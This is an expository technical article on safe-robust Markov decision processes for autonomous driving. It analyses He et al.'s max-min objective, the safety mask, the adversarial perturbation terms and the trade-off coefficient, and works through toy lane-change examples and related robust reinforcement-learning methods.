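# Safe-robust Markov decision processes: the max-min objective and its trade-off coefficient

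## Background: Markov decision processes, worst cases and safety limits

A safe-robust Markov decision process (SR-MDP) is a mathematical model for choosing a sequence of actions when information may be wrong and some actions are dangerous. *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) introduced it for self-driving cars. It draws on two older extensions of the ordinary Markov decision process: the robust version, which optimizes for the worst plausible environment, and the constrained version, which limits harm.

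### The ordinary process

A Markov decision process (MDP) has five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

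He and colleagues give their car five actions: keep speed, accelerate, brake, change lane left and change lane right. A toy version with invented numbers has two states, *clear* and *blocked*, where blocked means that a slow truck is ahead. Each step earns a reward of 1 in the clear state and 0 in the blocked state. On a clear road the car keeps its speed, and with probability 0.2 it comes up behind a truck by the next step. Once blocked, it reaches clear road with probability 0.5 by changing lane left and 0.4 by changing lane right. The other three actions leave it behind the truck. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

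A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. The usual goal is a policy with the highest expected discounted return,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

in which a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of a reward now, since $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$. Write $V^\pi(s)$ for this expected return when the process starts in state $s$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards:

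$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

Averaging the action values over the policy's own choices gives back the state value, and that is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

The value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the process goes next. If the toy car always changes left when blocked, the two equations (one per state) give 7.53 for clear and 6.16 for blocked. Braking once while blocked and then returning to the policy has an action value of $0.9\times 6.16 = 5.55$, so wasting one step lowers the value by about 0.6.

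With two states, the equations can be solved by hand. For larger problems, the standard method is to guess the values, put the guess into the right-hand side, take the result as the new guess, and repeat. To see why this works, suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ in any state. When both are put into the right-hand side and one result is subtracted from the other, the rewards cancel, leaving $\gamma$ times a weighted average of the differences. That average is at most $d$, so the new guesses differ by at most $\gamma d$. The equations map the true values to themselves, so taking those as one of the two guesses shows that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. A map with this property is called a contraction. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the full proof. The argument needs the rewards to cancel, so it applies only to rewards that stay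 fixed while the guess changes.

If the initial guess for the toy car is zero everywhere, the largest error falls from 7.53 to 6.53, 5.81 and 5.21 in the first three passes, and is below 0.04 after fifty. With $\gamma=0.99$, the same relative improvement could take about ten times as many passes.

Finding the best policy, rather than evaluating a given one, requires replacing the average over the policy's actions with a maximum over all actions. The map is still a contraction, and Grand-Clément shows that some best policy picks one fixed action in each state. In the toy car example, the best policy changes left when blocked. Changing right would be worth 5.63 from the same state.

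### The worst transition model

Those probabilities are usually estimated by counting what happened in past data. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, warn that the best policy for the estimated probabilities can be very sensitive to small errors in them and may do badly under the true ones. They trace the robust approach to this problem to Satia and Lave in 1973. Its modern form comes from Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, which was published in a journal in 2005, and from Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*.

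A robust MDP replaces the single transition model $p$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible models, and rates each policy by its return under the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,p),$$

where $R(\pi,p)$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ when the transition model is $p$.

Suppose the toy car has tried few left changes, so the data are consistent with any success probability from 0.2 to 0.8, while the estimate of 0.4 for right changes is reliable. In the worst case, a left change succeeds with probability 0.2, and always changing left is worth 3.91 from the blocked state. Always changing right is worth 5.63, so the robust policy changes right. If the estimate of 0.5 for left changes was correct, the robust policy's expected return is about half a point lower than that of always changing left.

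Iyengar determines the size of the uncertainty set by building it from statistical confidence regions around the estimated transition probabilities. If the set contains the true model with probability 95%, the robust policy earns at least its computed worst-case return with probability at least 95%.

The shape of the set matters as much as its size. For a general set, even working out the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. The usual remedy is an assumption called rectangularity: the adversary may choose the transitions out of each state (or, more strictly, for each state and action) without regard to its choices elsewhere. The problem then splits into small ones, and in the stricter case a Bellman equation returns,

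$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big],$$

which Iyengar proves to be a contraction with the same factor $\gamma$. The price is pessimism. If heavy rain makes every manoeuvre a little less reliable, the errors in the transition probabilities move together, but a rectangular set also admits combinations in which every state has its own separate bad luck. Goyal and Grand-Clément call such sets quite conservative for many applications, and propose one in which a few common factors drive all the transitions.

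Robust updates also take more computation, since each one contains a minimisation. For sets based on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, put the extra work at a logarithmic factor, which is practically nothing. This requires a method designed for the particular set. Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, timed one update on an inventory problem with 200 states and actions. The ordinary update took 0.04 seconds, while a robust one took 1.1 minutes with a general-purpose solver and 0.6 seconds with a specialised algorithm.

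### Max-min as a game

The order of the two operations, max outside and min inside, describes a game. The policy commits first. An adversary, often called nature, sees the policy and answers with the model that hurts it most. The game is zero-sum: whatever one side gains, the other loses. (In a general-sum game each side has an objective of its own, and the two need not be opposed.)

A single lane change can show why moving second is an advantage. The car picks a lane and the adversary blocks one. The car's payoff is 1 if its lane is free and 0 if not.

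| | Adversary blocks left | Adversary blocks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Car changes left** | 0 | 1 |
| **Car changes right** | 1 | 0 |

This is the game of matching pennies. If the car must commit to a lane first, the adversary blocks that lane and the car gets 0, so max-min is 0. If the adversary must commit first, the car takes the other lane and gets 1, so min-max is 1. In any game of this kind, max-min is at most min-max because moving second is never a disadvantage.

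Both sides can also randomise. The car then changes left with probability $x$, and the adversary knows $x$ but not which way the car will go. The car's expected payoff is $1-x$ if the adversary blocks left and $x$ if it blocks right. The car can guarantee the smaller of these, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at $x=0.5$. By the same reasoning, an adversary that commits first does best to block each lane half the time, which limits the car's expected payoff to 0.5 whatever the car does. Max-min and min-max are now both 0.5, so it no longer matters who commits first.

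The same numbers appear in robust MDPs. Grand-Clément gives an example that can easily be restated in terms of lane changes. There are two candidate models. In one, changing left always works and changing right never does, and in the other, only changing right works. The car chooses a direction every second step and earns 1 on the step after each success. Among policies that ignore the past, the best is to flip a coin each time, which has value $\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$, or 2.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. A policy with memory can reach 4.29 by flipping a coin only for the first choice, because the outcome reveals which direction works from then on.

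The gap closes if the set also contains every model between the two extremes. The adversary can then choose the model in which each lane works half the time. That model leaves nothing to learn, so every policy, with or without memory, earns 2.37. More generally, Grand-Clément shows that max-min equals min-max and that a policy without memory is good enough when the uncertainty set is closed, bounded, convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and rectangular by state. That policy may have to randomise, as it does here.

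Randomising brings no benefit under the stricter kind of rectangularity, because the adversary can set the odds for each action separately. It would block both lanes, and the coin flip would earn nothing. Iyengar proves that policies that pick one action per state are then sufficient, and Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude that the order of play makes no difference in their version of the game. Both results depend on the structure of the uncertainty set, since swapping the max and the min in an arbitrary max-min problem can change the value.

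### Limits on cost

A robust MDP still has only one measure of success, the return. Designers often care about something that they would rather not trade against reward at a fixed price, such as near-misses. The constrained MDP gives it a separate cost function $c$ and a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d.$$

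Suppose that every lane change forces a tight merge and has a cost of 1, and that the expected discounted cost from the blocked state may not exceed 3. Always changing left has an expected discounted cost of 3.84, which is over the limit. The best policy within the limit changes left with probability 0.58 when blocked and otherwise brakes. Its value from the blocked state is 4.82, compared with 6.16 without the limit. The best policy again randomises, although there is no adversary here. It mixes lane changes with braking, which has no cost, so that the expected discounted cost is exactly 3.

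A limit of this form applies to an average over the whole drive. It forbids no particular manoeuvre, and an unlucky drive can far exceed it. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) classify it as a cumulative constraint, along with caps on the probability that the total cost passes some threshold. They give an electric car's energy use before it reaches a charger as an example of a quantity suited to a cumulative limit. They contrast cumulative constraints with instantaneous ones, which must hold at every step.

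Neither extension replaces the other, and the toy car shows why a designer might want both in one model. The policy that keeps its expected cost at exactly 3 does so only if left changes succeed half the time. If the true probability is 0.2, the car needs more tries, each adding 1 to the cost, and the expected cost rises to 4.22, above the safety limit. The robust policy, which always changes right, protects the return against the bad model, but its cost is 4.38, well over the limit, because the robust objective doesn't count merges. Both problems occur at once in real traffic. He and colleagues point out that sensor noise and changes in the environment can occur together and push a driving agent into unsafe decisions, so the conditions that call for robustness are also the ones in which safety is most in doubt. One solution is to require the cost limit to hold even under the worst model.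 He and colleagues instead propose the SR-MDP, which combines an adversary with a rule that removes dangerous actions.

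## Stating the problem: seven components and one max-min objective

He et al. define the SR-MDP as a tuple of seven parts, $(S,A,p,r,\Delta,M_s,\gamma)$. Five are the parts of an ordinary MDP. The other two are $\Delta$, the perturbations an adversary chooses, and $M_s$, the safety mask. In the driving task, the seven parts are as follows.

| Part | In the driving task |
|---|---|
| $S$, states | 15 numbers: the relative distance and speed of the six nearest vehicles, and the car's own speed, acceleration and lane |
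| $A$, actions | Keep going, accelerate at 1.47 m/s², brake at 2 m/s², change lane left, change lane right |
| $p$, transitions | The traffic simulator SUMO, in which a standard driver model steers the other vehicles |
| $r$, reward | $e^{v/35-1}$ at speed $v$ (in m/s), minus $v/350$ for a lane change above 30 m/s, minus $0.5+v/100$ for a collision |
| $\Delta$, perturbations | A shift $\Delta_o$ in the observed state, and a probability distribution $\Delta_d$ over the five actions, which stands for a change in the dynamics |
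| $M_s$, safety mask | One entry per action: 0 if the action is allowed, $-\infty$ if it is judged unsafe |
| $\gamma$, discount factor | A number between 0 and 1 |

The reward for one step ranges from 0.37 at a standstill to 1 at the speed limit of 35 m/s, and a collision at that speed subtracts 0.85. The reward therefore already discourages crashes, but the reward from driving fast enough could offset the penalty. The mask adds a stricter safeguard, since the agent cannot take an action that the mask removes, however much reward it would bring.

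Adding $\Delta$ to an ordinary MDP introduces a second decision-maker, and adding $M_s$ makes the available actions depend on the state. The seven-part tuple doesn't fully specify the problem, because the objective also depends on the trade-off coefficient $\beta$, the mixing weight $\alpha$ in the adversary's objective, and limits on the size of the perturbations. So two SR-MDPs with the same tuple can have different best policies.

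### The printed objective

He and colleagues set the problem

$$\max_\pi\ \min_\Delta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)+\beta J_\Delta\big(s_t,\pi(s_t),Q^\pi(s_t),\Delta\big)\right],\qquad \beta>0.$$

The first term is the discounted return up to the last step $T$, which is 200 in the simulations. The second is the adversarial objective $J_\Delta$, multiplied by $\beta$. $J_\Delta$ combines the average action value under the distribution $\Delta_d$ with how far a shifted observation moves the action probabilities. It is computed from $\pi(s_t)$, the list of the policy's five action probabilities in state $s_t$, and $Q^\pi(s_t)$, the list of the five action values. The policy maximises the whole expression and the adversary minimises it.

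The formula doesn't specify whether the $\beta$ term counts once or at every step, what the mask does, or whether the perturbations change what the car sees and does during training. The rest of the paper explains all three, but its explanations make the problem rather different from what the max-min notation suggests.

### The adversarial term at every step

$J_\Delta$ has the time index $t$, but no bracket places it inside the sum, so it could count once or at every step. Suppose that $J_\Delta$ is $-0.1$ at each of 200 steps, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$. The term lowers the objective by 0.1 if it counts once, by 8.7 if it counts at every step with discounting, and by 20 if it counts at every step without discounting.

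The recursion that He and colleagues use to evaluate a policy supports the discounted version. They define the value of a state under perturbation as

$$V^{\pi,\Delta}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)+\beta J_\Delta\big(s,\pi(s),Q^\pi(s),\Delta\big),$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi,\Delta}(s')\big].$$

Putting the second line into the first, and repeating this for each later state, gives

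$$V^{\pi,\Delta}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\big[(r_0+\beta J_0)+\gamma(r_1+\beta J_1)+\gamma^2(r_2+\beta J_2)+\cdots\big],$$

where $r_t$ and $J_t$ are the reward and the adversarial objective at step $t$. Each step contributes its reward plus $\beta$ times its $J_\Delta$, and the discount applies to both.

He and colleagues' training target for the critic, the neural network that estimates action values, is slightly inconsistent with the rest of the paper because it lacks a bracket that would multiply $J_\Delta$ by $\gamma$. Taken literally, the printed formula changes the effective weight from $\beta$ to $\beta/\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the increase is 1%, which is too small to matter much.

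The recursion also changes the meaning of $Q^\pi$, which is the expected return in an ordinary MDP but here also includes the $\beta$ terms of every later step. The adversarial objective $J_\Delta$ is partly an average of action values, so $J_\Delta$ and $Q^\pi$ depend on each other. This circularity doesn't arise with an ordinary reward, and any proof that the recursion converges has to account for it.

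### A mask outside the objective

The mask appears in the tuple but not in the objective. It acts when the car picks an action. The policy network gives each action a score, the mask adds $-\infty$ to the scores of unsafe actions, and a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, gives those actions probability zero. The car draws its action from the resulting safe policy, $\pi_s$.

The training algorithm of He and colleagues uses the unmasked policy $\pi$ both to average the action values of the next state and to improve the policy. So the updates evaluate $\pi$, not the policy $\pi_s$ that the car follows. The obvious, stricter way to put the mask into the objective would be to restrict the maximisation to policies that never choose a masked action.

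The toy car from the background section shows how the two can differ. Suppose that the mask forbids left changes when the road is blocked. Under the mask, the best policy changes right and has a value of 5.63 from the blocked state. Now suppose that training ends with an unmasked policy that changes left with probability 0.96 and takes each of the other four actions with probability 0.01. Once the mask removes the left change, each of the four has probability 0.25, so the car tries the right lane only a quarter of the time and the value drops to 2.43. Experience can't directly correct the preference for the left lane, because the car never changes left from the blocked state and so never observes the result. The example is extreme, and a network that generalises well from other states may avoid the problem. Applying the mask inside the updates as well would remove it.

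### Perturbations that never reach the road

In the training algorithm, the car observes the true state, draws an action from $\pi_s$ at that state, and moves to the next state according to the unperturbed transition probabilities $p$. The adversary's output enters only through $J_\Delta$, so the car doesn't train with false sensor readings or unreliable manoeuvres, although a reader of the max-min formula would probably expect it to. He and colleagues feed the car shifted observations later, when they test the finished policies.

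For a fixed policy, then, nothing the adversary does can change the states, the actions or the rewards. The return comes out of the minimisation:

$$\min_\Delta\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(r_t+\beta J_t)\Big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]}_{\text{nominal return}}+\ \beta\,\min_\Delta\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t J_t\Big].$$

The adversary can also treat each state separately. Its choice in one state does not affect which states follow, and a low $J_\Delta$ in a later state can only reduce the action values that enter $J_\Delta$ earlier, so the adversary gains nothing by holding back now to do more damage later. It would have to plan ahead if its perturbations actually moved the car.

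### A cleaner statement

With these points settled, the problem reads

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi(M_s)}\ \min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{D}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)+\beta J_\Delta\big(s_t,\pi(s_t),Q^\pi(s_t),\Delta(s_t)\big)\Big)\right].$$

- $\Pi(M_s)$ is the set of policies with $\pi(a|s)=0$ whenever the mask marks action $a$ as unsafe in state $s$.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of rules that assign to each state a pair $(\Delta_o,\Delta_d)$ with $|\Delta_o|\le\eta_1$ and $|\Delta_d|\le\eta_2$, where $\Delta_d$ is a probability distribution over actions.
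- The subscripts on $\mathbb{E}$ show what the average runs over: the policy's choices and the ordinary transitions, with no contribution from $\Delta$.
- $Q^\pi$ is the action value from the recursion, with the later $\beta$ terms included.

He and colleagues include the bounds $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ in their definition of the adversary but not in the objective. The sum here has an infinite horizon, to match their recursion. The only substantive difference from their algorithm is that the restriction to $\Pi(M_s)$ applies during learning as well as on the road.

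Setting $\beta=0$ and every entry of the mask to 0 recovers the ordinary MDP. The adversary then has no effect, so the minimum drops out, $\Pi(M_s)$ contains every policy, and the objective is to maximise expected discounted return. Since He and colleagues require $\beta>0$, the ordinary MDP is only a limit of their family. Keeping the mask while setting $\beta=0$ gives an MDP in which each state has its own list of actions. This is easier than the full problem because the Bellman equation takes its maximum over the allowed actions and the usual contraction argument still works.

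Removing the mask while keeping $\beta$ positive leaves the robustness term on its own, and $\alpha$ determines the kind of robustness it measures. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, only the shift in the policy's action probabilities counts, so the objective becomes the return minus a penalty for that shift. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, only the average action value under $\Delta_d$ counts.

### An adversary that lowers the return itself

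The adversary in an SR-MDP cannot lower the return directly by picking the transition model, as the adversary in a robust MDP can.

A more recent model puts the attack on the actions. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, define an action-adversarial MDP for tasks with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. The policy chooses an action $a_t$, the adversary $\nu$ adds a perturbation $\delta_t$, and the agent executes $a_t+\delta_t$. No component of $\delta_t$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size. The problem is

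$$\max_\pi\ \min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states and $V_{\pi\circ\nu}$ is the expected discounted return when the agent executes the perturbed actions. Finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy is a full MDP in its own right, with the policy as part of the environment and the reward reversed. Training such an adversary would take extra samples and computation. Nie and colleagues avoid this by putting the minimum into the value recursion,

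$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q(s',a'+\delta)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward. They prove that this map is a contraction and that repeated updates lead to the policy's action values under the worst adversary. The minimum replaces the value of the next state with its worst case. In the SR-MDP recursion the ordinary average over the policy's actions stays in place, and the weighted $J_\Delta$ comes on top.

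In a robust or action-adversarial MDP, the expected return is at least the max-min value if the real disturbance lies within the set. The value of an SR-MDP therefore does not give a designer the same guarantee. Suppose that the toy car keeps its speed when it sees a clear road and changes left when it sees a blocked one, and that the adversary can make either look like the other. The two responses have no action in common, so the policy shift takes its maximum of 1 at every step. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha$ close to 0, this lowers the objective by 0.1 per step, or by a discounted total of 1 at $\gamma=0.9$. The objective from the blocked state is then about 5.16. But a car that really saw a clear road whenever a truck was ahead would keep its speed for ever and earn nothing. The policy-shift term measures how much the car's behaviour changes, so it approximates the lost return only if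 $\beta$ is well chosen. He and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees of robustness and safety to future research.

In practice the two approaches are less far apart. Nie and colleagues also train with a weight, $\omega$, between 0 and 1. For a policy $\mu$ that picks one action per state, they maximise

$$\omega\,Q\big(s,\mu(s)\big)+(1-\omega)\,Q_{\text{adv}}\big(s,\mu(s)+\delta^*\big),$$

where $Q$ is the ordinary action value, $Q_{\text{adv}}$ is the action value under the worst adversary, and $\delta^*$ is the worst perturbation of the current action. They do this to protect nominal performance. Sometimes an improvement in one term would worsen the other, and the algorithm then removes the conflicting part of each update. Both terms are returns in the same units, so $\omega$ is simply a share: 1 gives ordinary training, and 0 gives the max-min problem. For any $\omega$ above 0, the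 algorithm no longer solves exactly the problem for which Nie and colleagues prove convergence. Still, their weight belongs to the training method and leaves the definition of the best robust policy alone, whereas changing $\beta$ changes the SR-MDP itself. The coefficient $\beta$ also has no upper limit, and it has to convert a mixture of a policy shift and an action value into units of reward.

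### A limit, then a fixed weight, then a limit

A fixed weight is unusual in this research group's work. Their earlier method for lane changes puts a limit on the effect of the perturbations. He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, also use a seven-part tuple, $(S,A,p,r,c,\Delta,\gamma)$, but it has a constraint function $c$ where the SR-MDP has a mask. Only the observations are under attack. The adversary may multiply the observed state by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and add or subtract up to 0.05. The function $c$ adds up the resulting changes in the policy, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, at the current state and the next one. The problem is

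$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(s,s',\Delta)\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 for a quantity that can be as large as 2, so the perturbations must have almost no effect on the policy. The adversary comes from Bayesian optimisation, a search method that builds a statistical model of which perturbations do the most damage and uses it to choose which to try next. As in the SR-MDP, the car trains on true states and receives perturbed ones only in testing.

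The algorithm subtracts $\lambda c$ from the action values of the next state, the same place where the SR-MDP recursion adds $\beta J_\Delta$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the policy change exceeds the limit and falls while the change is below it. The designer sets the limit, and training finds the $\lambda$ that enforces it. If $\lambda$ were fixed, the result would be very close to an SR-MDP with no mask and $\alpha$ near 0, except that $c$ counts two states at a time.

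The same paper also tests the method without its constraint terms, which amounts to a weight of zero. It made no progress over five training runs. This is surprising if the terms only add robustness, and the paper offers two possible explanations: the constraint may push the agent to explore, or the additional directions in the policy updates may help learning. Soft actor-critic, a standard method with no robustness term, finished training with a return of 120.4, against 121.4 for the constrained method, so the test doesn't show that the ordinary objective is too hard for this task. More likely, this particular algorithm explores too little without the extra terms. This is a reason for caution when a comparison against a weight of zero seems to show the benefits of robustness.

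Other work by the group kept the limit but changed the adversary. *Towards safe autonomous driving* replaces the search with an adversary trained alongside the policy, and still bounds the policy's change. He, Lou and colleagues also used a constrained method in *Robust decision making for autonomous vehicles at highway on-ramps*, which handles disturbances in the environment and in the observations together.

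The SR-MDP of 2024 keeps the trained adversary and both kinds of perturbation, adds the mask, and replaces the limit with a fixed weight $\beta$. He et al. don't explain the replacement. Handling two kinds of perturbation didn't require it, since the on-ramp method had already handled both under a constraint. A fixed weight is simpler because there is no multiplier to adjust during training, but its meaning is less direct. A designer can check whether a finished policy meets a limit of 0.0001 on its change, but can tell little from a value of $\beta$ until someone has trained a policy with it.

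The group soon went back to limits in *Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning* (2024), which keeps both the perturbed policy and a cost within specified bounds when an adversary attacks observations. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) return to the two-part adversary in *Toward Trustworthy Policy Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, published in the Chinese journal Acta Automatica Sinica, and extend the approach to continuous actions. They treat the car and the dynamics perturbation as opponents in a zero-sum game. Their algorithm maximises cumulative reward while constraining the effect of both kinds of perturbation on the policy, and they compare how the trained models perform under different upper bounds on the constraint.

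## Choosing the adversary: what it may perturb and what it wants

In an SR-MDP the adversary minimises

$$J_\Delta=(\alpha-1)J_o+\alpha J_d,\qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

The observation term $J_o$ measures how much the policy's action probabilities change when the observed state shifts. The dynamics term $J_d$ is an average of action values. Since $\alpha-1$ is negative, the adversary gains by making $J_o$ large and $J_d$ small, so it looks for sensor errors that change the car's behavior and for actions that would turn out badly. Neither term exactly measures lost return, so the usefulness of the objective depends on how well the two terms approximate it.

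### The observation term

Let $P$ be the policy's action probabilities at the true state and $P'$ its action probabilities at the shifted state. He and colleagues compare each of them with the midpoint $M=\frac{1}{2}(P+P')$:

$$J_o=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P'\,\|\,M),\qquad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}.$$

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in bits. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the car sees the true state or the shifted one, and an onlooker sees only the car's next action. $J_o$ is the average amount of information that the action gives about the result of the flip.

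Take a car with two actions. At the true state it changes left with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1, and at the shifted state it does each with probability 0.5. The midpoint is 0.7 and 0.3, so

$$J_o=\tfrac12\Big(0.9\log_2\tfrac{0.9}{0.7}+0.1\log_2\tfrac{0.1}{0.3}\Big)+\tfrac12\Big(0.5\log_2\tfrac{0.5}{0.7}+0.5\log_2\tfrac{0.5}{0.3}\Big)\approx 0.147.$$

If the shift reversed the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, $J_o$ would be 0.53. It reaches its maximum of 1 (0.69 with natural logarithms) when the two distributions have no action in common. The plain Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,P')$ has no maximum and becomes infinite if the car never takes one of its usual actions at the shifted state, so a single such state could outweigh the rest of the objective.

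$J_o$ does not measure the consequences of a change. A switch from keeping speed to accelerating counts the same on an empty road as it does close behind a truck.

### Limits on the shift

The adversary is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a raw number $x$ for each observed quantity. It then shifts that quantity by $\eta_1\tanh x$. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the shift stays within $\eta_1$, and training needs no separate constraint. With $\eta_1=0.05$, raw outputs of 0.5, 2 and 10 give shifts of 0.023, 0.048 and 0.050.

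The same scale factor applies to all 15 numbers in the car's observation, which include distances, speeds and a lane index. That makes sense only if the numbers are on comparable scales. For a distance, a shift of 0.05 is an error of 10 metres if a value of 1 stands for 200 metres, but 5 centimetres if the input is in metres.

The network finds a damaging shift within the limit, but it may not be the worst one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) points out that simple gradient methods can't start the search from a shift of zero, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its slope is zero. One solution in the paper is to add noise to the search. Another is to compute an upper limit on the divergence over all allowed shifts and train the policy to reduce that instead. This upper limit can overestimate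 the worst case, whereas a trained adversary can only underestimate it.

### A bad action in place of changed dynamics

The dynamics term is

$$J_d=\sum_a \Delta_d(a)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

A softmax turns the adversary's five remaining outputs into the weights $\Delta_d(a)$. A weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest number, so the ideal adversary puts nearly all its weight on the worst action, and $J_d$ comes close to $\min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$.

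In the toy example from the background section, a car that always changes left when blocked has action values of 6.16 for changing left, 6.04 for changing right and 5.55 for each of the other three actions (leaving out the $\beta$ terms that the SR-MDP adds to $Q^\pi$). Equal weights give $J_d=5.77$, and the worst choice of weights gives 5.55, the value of wasting one step. A change in the dynamics can do much more harm. If left changes succeed only one time in five, the value drops to 3.91. $J_d$ doesn't capture that loss, because the action values assume the ordinary transition probabilities.

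So the name "dynamics perturbation" overstates what $\Delta_d$ covers. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that even attacks that actually replace the agent's action can produce only some changes in the environment. If the truck ahead brakes harder than the simulator's driver model allows, none of the car's own five actions can reproduce the effect.

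The softmax also makes the limit $\eta_2$ redundant, since no probability can exceed 1. A designer can specify a smaller sensor error by lowering $\eta_1$, but has no similar control over $\Delta_d$. $\Delta_d$ also covers all five actions, including those that the safety mask forbids. The lowest action value may belong to accelerating into the truck, which the masked car never does, so the critic has to extrapolate that value from other states. Adding the mask to the adversary's scores before the softmax would solve both problems.

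The dynamics term has a sensible but indirect effect on training. Once the action values are fixed, $J_d$ doesn't depend on the policy's action probabilities. It influences the policy only through the critic, by lowering the value of states where one wrong action would have very bad consequences. Training then favours driving that leaves more room for error.

### What the mixing weight does

$\Delta_o$ appears only in $J_o$ and $\Delta_d$ only in $J_d$, so the adversary can choose each without regard to the other. Its ideal choice is the same for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The mixing weight matters to the policy, whose objective contains $J_o$ with weight $\beta(1-\alpha)$ and $J_d$ with weight $\beta\alpha$. (In practice one network produces both perturbations, so $\alpha$ also affects how well it learns each.)

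Setting $\alpha=0.5$ does not give the two terms equal influence, because they have different scales. $J_o$ is at most 1, while action values can approach 100 with rewards of up to 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$. If the worst action in some state is worth 20 less than the policy's usual one, then at $\alpha=0.5$ that gap changes $J_\Delta$ by 10, while a complete change of behaviour changes it by 0.5. The two effects would be equal at $\alpha\approx 0.05$.

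### From a changed policy to lost return

The argument for $J_o$ starts from the fact that a false observation doesn't change the road or the other vehicles, so it can lower the return only by changing what the car does. A policy whose action probabilities stay the same under every allowed shift in the observation therefore loses no return.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a bound. In their state-adversarial MDP, the adversary replaces the observation of state $s$ with some $\hat s$ from an allowed set $B(s)$, and the true state evolves as usual. Let $V^\pi$ be the policy's value without the adversary and $\tilde V^\pi$ its value under the strongest one. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, then

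$$\max_s\big[V^\pi(s)-\tilde V^\pi(s)\big]\le 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\ \max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big).$$

Here $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of actions. For the car with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 that became 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0.4. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits total variation in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, connects the bound to the SR-MDP. Applied to both halves of $J_o$, it gives

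$$D_{TV}\le\sqrt{2\ln 2\cdot J_o}.$$

In the example the right-hand side is 0.45, slightly above the true 0.4.

At $\gamma=0.99$ the constant in front of $R_{\max}$ is 19,802. Suppose the divergence is $7\times10^{-4}$, about what He and colleagues measured for their group's earlier lane-change method under attack. The total variation is at most 0.031, and the bound on the loss is about 620 $R_{\max}$. No return can exceed 100 $R_{\max}$, so the bound is uninformative.

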